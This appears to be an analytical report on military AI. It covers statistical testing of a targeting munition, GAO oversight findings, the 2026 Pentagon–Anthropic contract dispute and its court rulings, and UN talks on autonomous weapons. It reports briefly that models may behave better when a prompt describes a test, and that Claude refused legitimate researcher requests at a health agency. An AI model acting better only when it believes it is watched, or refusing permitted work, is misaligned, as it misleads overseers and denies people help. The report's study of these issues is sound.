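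A senior official must also sign off on the figure of 1 in 1,000. An engineer can report whether the munition meets it, but deciding how much risk to impose on farmers is not an engineering question. In the United States, the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons would be a natural place for that decision.

Before each mission, the commander signs a statement that her plan falls within the tested conditions. If the tests took place in July and she launches in January, she can learn little from the engineers' signatures about how well the munition will distinguish launchers from tractors in snow. A one-page list of tested conditions would help her more than a long report.

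### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers fly the munition's sensors past *n* civilian vehicles and the munition selects none of them as a target. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, since the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers often treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound, or the rule of three.

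Thirty trials of a munition without a failure show only that its failure rate is probably below about 10 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the munition fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

Firing 3,000 munitions at $50,000 each would cost $150 million, so an army will not run the test that way. Testers can instead carry the munition's sensors on an ordinary aircraft, which lets them examine many vehicles in one flight. They can also simulate rare or dangerous situations, although a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include.

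The rule of three also assumes that each trial is independent and resembles the conditions of use. Three thousand video frames of the same tractor are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If only 100 of the vehicles stood in snow, a perfect score shows that the failure rate in snow is probably below 3 per cent, but no more than that. Maven reportedly did far worse at identifying tanks in snow. An enemy can also create conditions that nobody tested, for example by hiding launchers under the frames of farm lorries.

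A rate of 1 in 1,000 applies to each vehicle the munition examines, so if it passes 50 civilian vehicles on a flight, it has about a 5 per cent chance of wrongly attacking one. Over 200 such flights, the army should expect about ten wrongful attacks. Cutting this to one would require a rate of 1 in 10,000, and testers would need 30,000 trials without a wrongful attack to demonstrate it. The army could get a better result by using the munition only where there are no civilian vehicles, as the ICRC proposes.

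Engineers can check some requirements without running thousands of trials. A timer that stops the search after ten minutes can be a few lines of code, and an engineer can inspect all of it. The software that recognises launchers may have learned millions of numerical settings from examples, and she would learn almost nothing from reading them. It is therefore sensible to rely as much as possible on limits of time and place, which engineers can verify more easily.

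### Where the method fails for a language model

If the army puts a general-purpose language model in a headquarters to help plan attacks, the principles are the same as for the munition, but most of the later steps become much harder.

A team can list some of the model's hazards, such as an invented source, a missing caveat or a hospital among the proposed targets. The list is never complete, because staff can ask the model anything, whereas the munition performs one task. The obvious requirement, "do not propose unlawful targets", is also harder to test than a ten-minute limit, because the tester has to judge how much harm to civilians would be excessive, and two competent lawyers may disagree.

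The testing arithmetic also doesn't work for questions put to a model. Three thousand clean trials are evidence about vehicles like those in the trials, but nobody knows which questions officers will ask in the next war. A model's answer can change with the wording or language of a question, or when the same question is asked again. Models may also behave better when the prompt describes a test, as Chupilkin found, so a clean result may hold only under test conditions.

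The buyer may also lack the evidence to explain a failure. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on the anonymous website Bot Mutiny, reports that an Air Force respondent to GAO's survey complained about a lack of transparency in the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. Without that information, few people could honestly sign a statement that they understand what the model will do.

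Armies cannot write a complete specification for a staff officer either, and they still let officers plan attacks. But an officer has passed years of training and can explain her reasoning to a superior. A model's mistake, unlike hers, can also appear in every headquarters that uses it. An army that wants to treat the model like a junior officer has to pay for senior people to check its work, as they would check a junior officer's.

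A better option is to give the model a narrower task, such as reading the file on each proposed target and returning the date when someone last checked the building's use. Testers could check its answers on 3,000 files whose dates they already know. If the dates are in a well-kept database, an ordinary search would find them without a language model and would be even easier to test.

For open-ended planning, the army can set requirements for how the model is used. Staff might have to confirm each target with a source the model did not use, and engineers might have to ensure that the model's output cannot reach a weapon automatically. Testers could then plant errors in that output to test the people and the software together.

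### What the auditors found

GAO's survey gives some idea of how far real projects have got. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including all five of its armed services, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. According to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, one project uses sensors to track enemy drones from the army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle, and another uses agents to help small Marine Corps units make decisions when they are cut off from their commanders.

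The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO included information about the projects up to March 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest tally of the answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements aligned with the 2021 responsible AI tenets | Four had none |
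| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

Creating a committee seems easier than writing a requirement for it to enforce. It is especially worrying that four respondents' offices had identified no operational risks, because the team in the munition example could not write any requirements until it had imagined the bus.

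These answers do not show that any of the systems is dangerous. The tenets are broad themes such as governance and workforce, and engineers may have written sound safety requirements without connecting them to those themes. Ten projects also cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher.

In 2022 the Pentagon set out 64 lines of effort for turning its principles into practice and named an office to lead each one. As of April 2026, 29 remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The working council where the armed services and agencies share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had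 during that time. Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble getting practices from other parts of the department while building their own governance structure, according to Bot Mutiny. The Marine Corps said in its survey response that tools for responsible AI were not available for classified work.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give its Responsible AI Council a charter that defines members' duties and how often they meet. Without one, the council could lapse again, and the department would struggle to resolve problems such as offices interpreting the guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO also recommended that the Pentagon address the needs of its short-staffed responsible AI division, whose ten authorised posts include one for an AI ethicist.

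Some of these problems are old. In 2022 GAO recommended that the Pentagon define who does what when its offices collaborate on AI. According to the DoD Inspector General, delays in issuing two basic policy documents had left the rest of the department unclear about the chief AI office's role as of June 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce, which makes it harder to find qualified people to sign for a system. GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce.

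### Buying rules and the test office

Engineers mostly build what a contract requires, so the rules for buying software largely determine whether anyone writes down a requirement. The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the software acquisition pathway, a procedure designed for small, frequent releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed two hypothetical projects, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning stage. At each required document or decision, they checked whether the rules covered what the project needed.

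The rules consistently supported cybersecurity and building software in modules. They gave weak guidance or none on managing training data, tracing how a model was built, deciding when to retrain it, and handling drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions no longer match the training data. Supplementary guidance fills some of these gaps, but the documents that every project must complete do not include it. A team buying the loitering munition's software could therefore finish its paperwork without deciding what to do if the enemy repaints its launchers.

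Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the standard documents, which would be simpler than creating a separate system. They used fictional projects, so they tested the rules but not the people who apply them. A careful office could fill the gaps by itself, but other offices would have to relearn the same lessons unless the offices share them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* urges agencies to share these lessons.

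Most spending on weapons goes through other pathways. GAO found that the policies for these pathways largely leave out the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was to formalise user feedback, which the Navy thought its policy already covered.

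The Pentagon also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while a Senate bill would give it more work on autonomous weapons. The armed services also run their own tests, so the cuts do not end testing. But the services want their weapons to succeed, and an independent tester has less reason to accept weak evidence, such as 3,000 frames of the same tractor.

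The Pentagon agreed to both of GAO's recommendations in an email, but had carried out neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported. Officials told GAO the council had stopped meeting because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. They thought the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while its parent office was restructuring. In a speech in January, Hegseth argued more broadly that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

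He could be right about a particular weapon, but that comparison depends on how imperfect the weapon is, and without testing the department can only guess. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. That is true of target recognition, because a munition that mistakes tractors for launchers endangers farmers and wastes ammunition. It is less true of the ten-minute limit, which protects civilians but will let some launchers escape. The army has to decide whether to accept that loss, which testing can only estimate.

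### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

A weapons review must establish whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Few states are known to conduct these reviews systematically, and they rarely publish the results. One review of an artillery shell may be valid for decades, but software can change much faster. If engineers update a munition's target recognition every two weeks, repeating 3,000 trials for each of the 26 versions would take 78,000 trials a year.

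A reviewer can approve a particular version of a system for a particular type of target and set of conditions, and list the changes that require another review. The list would include adding a new type of target, but not correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen. Retraining is harder to classify, because a retrained model may be more accurate overall but misidentify some vehicles that the previous version identified correctly. The Pentagon's directive requires a new senior review after a substantial change, so somebody has to decide what counts as substantial. An army could set a measurable threshold, such as requiring review of any version that classifies more than 1 in 1,000 recorded vehicles differently from the approved one.

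Testers can run each new version of the software on the same recordings within hours. But if the developers see the results every time, they will gradually fit the software to those recordings, and its score will rise even if it performs no better in the field. The testers should therefore keep some recordings secret and replace them regularly.

Engineers can also keep the area limit, the timer and the abort function in separate software that the updates do not change. The evidence for those functions then remains valid when the target recognition changes. This helps less with a weapon that continues to learn after launch, because nobody can test its later versions in advance. A reviewer could approve only the fixed limits and would have to assume that the weapon might attack anything within them.

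States have not settled whether the duty to review weapons covers language models in planning software. An army that decides to review one can require the supplier by contract to keep the approved version available and give notice before changing it. Otherwise the supplier could replace the model without warning, and the approval would apply to a version that the headquarters no longer uses.

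## Whether AI companies may restrict military use

A supplier can also use a contract to limit what the military does with its model. In 2026 such limits led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, even where the law allowed them. The government then tried to bar the company from federal work. Two courts, applying different laws, reached opposite results on whether it could.

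### What Anthropic accepted and what it refused

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work was already looser than the one for ordinary customers, permitting analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

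In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every remaining restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

These exceptions left the military many uses for Claude. It could propose targets for a person to approve, as it reportedly did in Iran, and help to spy on foreigners. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported foreign intelligence work and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but he objected to building them with today's models.

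Both exceptions also have unclear boundaries. A gun that fires at incoming missiles without human input is autonomous, but the missiles carry no people. If an agency asks Claude to study the movements of 5,000 people in one city, lawyers could disagree about whether that is mass surveillance.

### The "any lawful use" order

On 9 January 2026, while the two sides were still negotiating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can object to a use only on the ground that it is illegal, and the government's lawyers are the first to judge whether it is.

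A use can be lawful because Congress considered and allowed it, or because nobody has yet made a rule against it. The Pentagon's argument is strongest for uses that Congress has considered, while Anthropic objects to domestic surveillance, where it believes the law has not kept up.

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also has provisions on such suppliers, and officials could read a restriction as interference with the chain of command that the memorandum protects. A presidential memorandum instructs agencies, so it can influence which contracts they sign, but it cannot by itself require a company to sell.

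### The Pentagon's case

Voters choose the president, Congress funds the armed forces and can investigate them, and courts can punish soldiers who break the law, but nobody elects the directors of a software company. When Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic, he wrote that its true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide the country's fate in war.

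The Pentagon also argues that a restricted model could fail soldiers in battle. For example, a base under attack by 60 drones might use a model to recommend which to shoot first. If the model refuses the request as forbidden autonomous warfare, people could die while an officer rewords it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs "full access to Anthropic's models" if they are part of its sensitive systems, according to a report carried by radio station WFMD.

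Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy, and such a call would have loosened the limit. Even so, a company executive would have decided during an emergency whether a commander could use her own software, which is close to what Hegseth feared.

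Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier sells the military something essential and keeps control over lawful uses of it. The uncertainty grows with the number of suppliers. A headquarters may run software from 50 companies, and if each had its own moral limits, no commander could keep track of them.

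### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" its expertise in running operations. An aircraft maker similarly states the heaviest load its transport plane can carry, and an air force doesn't usually regard that limit as a veto.

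The comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a concern about reliability. But its main objection was that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can lawfully buy location records from data brokers, but until recently it lacked the staff to turn millions of them into a file on each person. A better model would weaken Anthropic's argument about weapons but strengthen its argument about surveillance, because the files would be more complete.

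Anthropic's third argument was that it could decline to sell. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. He also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

That offer is the best answer to the charge of seeking a veto. A commander whose supplier refuses a use can buy a different product, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. The charge would be more serious if every company with a good enough model kept the same two limits, because together they would be setting government policy. It would also be more serious if a supplier announced a new limit in the middle of a war, when replacing its software could take months, but Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms from the start.

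### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

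Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had made its own deal with the Pentagon, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. The war on Iran began the following day, and the military was still using Claude.

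Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No agreement followed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the orders in her case until she could decide it. It left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and change suppliers by ordinary lawful means (Lin, 2026). Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government appealed on 2 April, and the appeals court for California later put the appeal on hold at both sides' request.

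The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. Michael's memo justifying the designation said that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had accepted the two restrictions for about two years and given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that time. Lin concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to such sweeping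 penalties.

She also found that Hegseth had misused the law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as covering hidden attacks, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not. The government had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand.

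By then the government had largely abandoned its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Its lawyers argued instead that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware. That argument complicates the government's wider position, because if the Pentagon cannot tell what a model might do, it has less reason to trust any company's model with an autonomous weapon.

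### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, as Mondaq's law-firm analysis *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

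| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Made the designation unlawful | Harmless error |
| Result | Permanent injunction against this designation | This designation remains in force |

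The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would violate its terms. Lin had treated both incidents as minor. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object.

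The majority's worry is reasonable in general, since a model that refuses at the wrong moment is dangerous whatever its maker intended. But it applies to any model trained to refuse some requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than other opaque models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

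Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have ruled on it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. There is no sign yet of an appeal against Lin's August judgment.

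For now, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its contracts. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Neither restriction is among the two exceptions in the court record, so he may have been describing the stricter terms for commercial customers. Those terms could matter to defence contractors who buy the commercial product.

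Lin ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on how much discretion Hegseth has to exclude a supplier. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, or how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept its limits, because the department could buy from a company that has none.

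### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Other companies did agree to allow lawful use, though some added conditions. The comparison is incomplete because OpenAI published only parts of its contract, and the terms for Google and xAI come from press reports.

| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Most uses | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance |
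| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Not where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law |
| Google (reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Should not happen without appropriate human oversight | Mass surveillance should not happen without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI (reported) | All lawful uses | No exception reported | No exception reported |

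Critics of OpenAI's contract objected that it mostly restates rules the Pentagon already has to follow. For example, its weapons clause forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, but Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. If Pentagon officials approved an autonomous drone under the directive, the clause would probably allow the drone, which Anthropic's exception would have ruled out.

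OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen the terms. If that reading is right, the clause adds protection, because NSPM-11 has since ordered a revision of the directive. A contract can also give the company a right to complain where it would otherwise have none. But OpenAI could enforce the old standard only if the Pentagon, or eventually a court, accepted its interpretation.

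The first published wording on surveillance drew the same criticism. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the ban covers deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data bought from companies. This is an improvement, since buying such data is often legal. But the words "intentional" and "deliberate" leave a gap, because an agency that collects Americans' messages while targeting foreigners could say it did not intend to watch the Americans.

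The reported Google terms are also weaker in their wording. They use "should not", which is softer than "shall not", and "appropriate" oversight is as vague as the American standard for weapons. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which The Information published in March and Lin's order quotes. He had an interest in criticizing them, since he runs a competitor that had just lost the work. OpenAI argued that it relied on technical measures as well as on wording. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software and have staff with security clearances involved. Keeping the model in the cloud prevents the military from installing it in a drone that must work without a radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them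 to drones that have a link.

### What a supplier can check on a classified network

A limit in a contract is useful only if somebody can find out when the customer breaks it. On classified networks Anthropic could find out very little. Lin's order describes the arrangement, which the government did not dispute:

- Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.
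- The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic does not supervise those tests.
- Anthropic cannot see what users ask Claude. The military version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either, and the scoring software cannot block anything.

The usage policy was therefore a promise that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The promise often came from a contractor whose platform included Claude, so Anthropic might have had to make even a complaint through a company with its own military business to protect.

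A company that can see only some of the prompts might not be able to tell how its model is being used. Suppose an agency has the location records of 40 million Americans and gives them to the model 1,000 people at a time. To an employee who saw one batch, it would look like an ordinary investigation. Only someone who knew there were 40,000 batches would recognise mass surveillance. With weapons, a user may ask the model to pick out launchers in an image without indicating whether a person will check the answer before a missile is launched.

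A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, and the refusals will still work on a network the supplier cannot see. They are the one limit Anthropic could enforce by itself. But the model, like the employee, judges only from the text in front of it. It may refuse a legitimate request, as happened at the disease-control agency, or help with a forbidden one that a user has split into harmless-looking parts. The D.C. Circuit's majority also counted the way Anthropic trains Claude as part of the risk, because training could constrain military operations, so trained refusals give the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude the model.

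A supplier can also ask how its AI is being used, but this too has become risky. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor how Claude was used in an operation, Michael's memo listed the question among the reasons for designating the company.

An inspector with a security clearance could do better than any of these. She could read the logs, count how many people an agency had searched for, and tell both the agency and the supplier whether the agency had kept to the contract, without revealing the operation to the supplier. She would need access to the whole system, including the software that receives the model's answers, and she should not report only to the officials whose work she checks. None of the four companies is publicly known to have such an arrangement with the Pentagon.

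## Whether new binding rules are needed

A contract between the Pentagon and a software company binds only those two parties. A limit has to be in a treaty to bind every army, and in a statute to stop the next defence secretary from cancelling it. About 100 governments want binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Russia says existing law is enough, and the United States wants governments to agree in more detail on how that law applies.

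### What a treaty could add

Governments that accept the same law still disagree about what it permits. The ICRC would rule out a two-hour hunt for missile launchers over a suburb, while American policy might allow it. A treaty could settle such cases for every state that joined. Austria warned in September 2026 that states would otherwise develop "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

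A treaty could also help rivals limit their weapons together. Suppose two opposing armies would both prefer that neither side used drones that hunt people. Neither will give up the drones alone, because it would then lose more of its own soldiers. If each could check that the other was keeping its promise, both might give them up.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that weapons built to attack people could spread to armed groups and police forces. Under human-rights law, police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A sensor that matches a person to a stored profile cannot determine whether an arrest would be enough.

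Opponents of new binding rules value flexibility, because an army can rewrite its guidance when technology changes, whereas amending a treaty requires many governments to agree and can take years. India asked other states not to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. Flexibility is useful for technical details, such as how to test a sensor, but a government can withdraw guidance as easily as it wrote it, as President Trump did with the 2024 rules on surveillance.

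A more serious worry is that only scrupulous states would comply. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion article in favour of enforceable rules, concedes that a common policy would not by itself stop unethical governments. But those governments can also break the existing ban on attacking civilians, and nobody proposes repealing it for that reason.

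The case for a new binding rule depends on how much it would disadvantage the states that obey it. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict would disadvantage them little, because few commanders want such weapons. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people could cause a defending army to lose its trench line if the attacker ignores the ban and jams the defender's radio links.

Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before any army had used them widely. It has no inspections, yet armies seem to have kept to it. But armies had little need for the lasers, whereas autonomous drones are useful and already in combat. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins, who co-wrote the 2015 objection about acting for the right reasons, told the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots*, 2026) that people seeking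 a ban had "basically lost that race". He may be too pessimistic, since many states gave up anti-personnel mines after decades of use, although the largest military powers did not.

### The Geneva talks from 2014 to 2025

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons, such as the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Members began holding informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up a formal expert group, whose history is in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 members asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch,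 chaired this work and wrote a draft that the group revised repeatedly. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from his draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and other equipment "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target and kill someone "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

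Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. The chair thought the new wording meant the same thing, but Aurel Sari doubts this in his article. Suppose a radar, a drone and a computer at headquarters share data, and their roles change from one attack to the next. They weren't designed as a single weapon, but they operate together whenever one finds a target and another strikes it. The new wording may cover all three, in which case states might have to include the radar in a weapons review. It could also cover targeting software at a command post, which may fall outside the Pentagon's directive.

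The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. It originally put judgment before control, and a Korean campaigner describes the dispute over the order in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. Egypt objected that if control came first, a state could claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device. The United States wanted the new order, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea.

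The new order stayed, but Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence. Under it, however people exercise control, they "need to exercise judgement" about which measures the law requires and must carry out those measures in practice. This answers much of Egypt's objection, because a stop button alone would not be enough. But the sentence does not require anyone to approve each attack. A commander could use her judgement beforehand by limiting where and for how long the weapon may search, which is close to the American position.

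Another dispute was over whether to write "the specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Pakistan feared that under the first wording, which the experts adopted, people who merely matched a profile could count as a specific group. A weapon that chose its own victims among them might then escape the definition. The Pentagon's directive deals with a similar problem by limiting a target group to a particular formation or flotilla. A short explanatory sentence in the Geneva text could have done the same.

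The group removed several provisions to reach consensus:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Text adopted in September |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Explicit ban on use | No explicit ban |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Included | Left out |
| Legal review after modification | Included | Left out |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Left out |
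| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature | No such limit |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The August draft already lacked the earlier limit on targets and had no ban on weapons that target people.

Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so these omissions do not make any weapon lawful. They matter more for later talks, where supporters of the missing provisions will have to get them reinstated. The ICRC regretted that the report mostly restates general rules, without the operational guidance that developers and soldiers need. An engineer could not use the report to set a time limit or an acceptable error rate.

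### The October vote and the November conference

In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions.

The General Assembly decides by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states. The October vote does not show that 163 states want a treaty, because "an instrument" could be a non-binding declaration. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW and made up a narrow majority of its members.

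The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, Khaama Press reported. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

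Their objections differed, judging by their statements at the September meeting. Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more meeting time and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, but it did not reject an instrument in principle. Israel was ready to continue talking but stressed that the experts' report did not settle the legal status of any outcome in advance.

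China wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. It did not join the opposition in September or ask for a treaty. Norway wanted a treaty and was willing to combine binding rules with practical guidelines.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the last night. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors.

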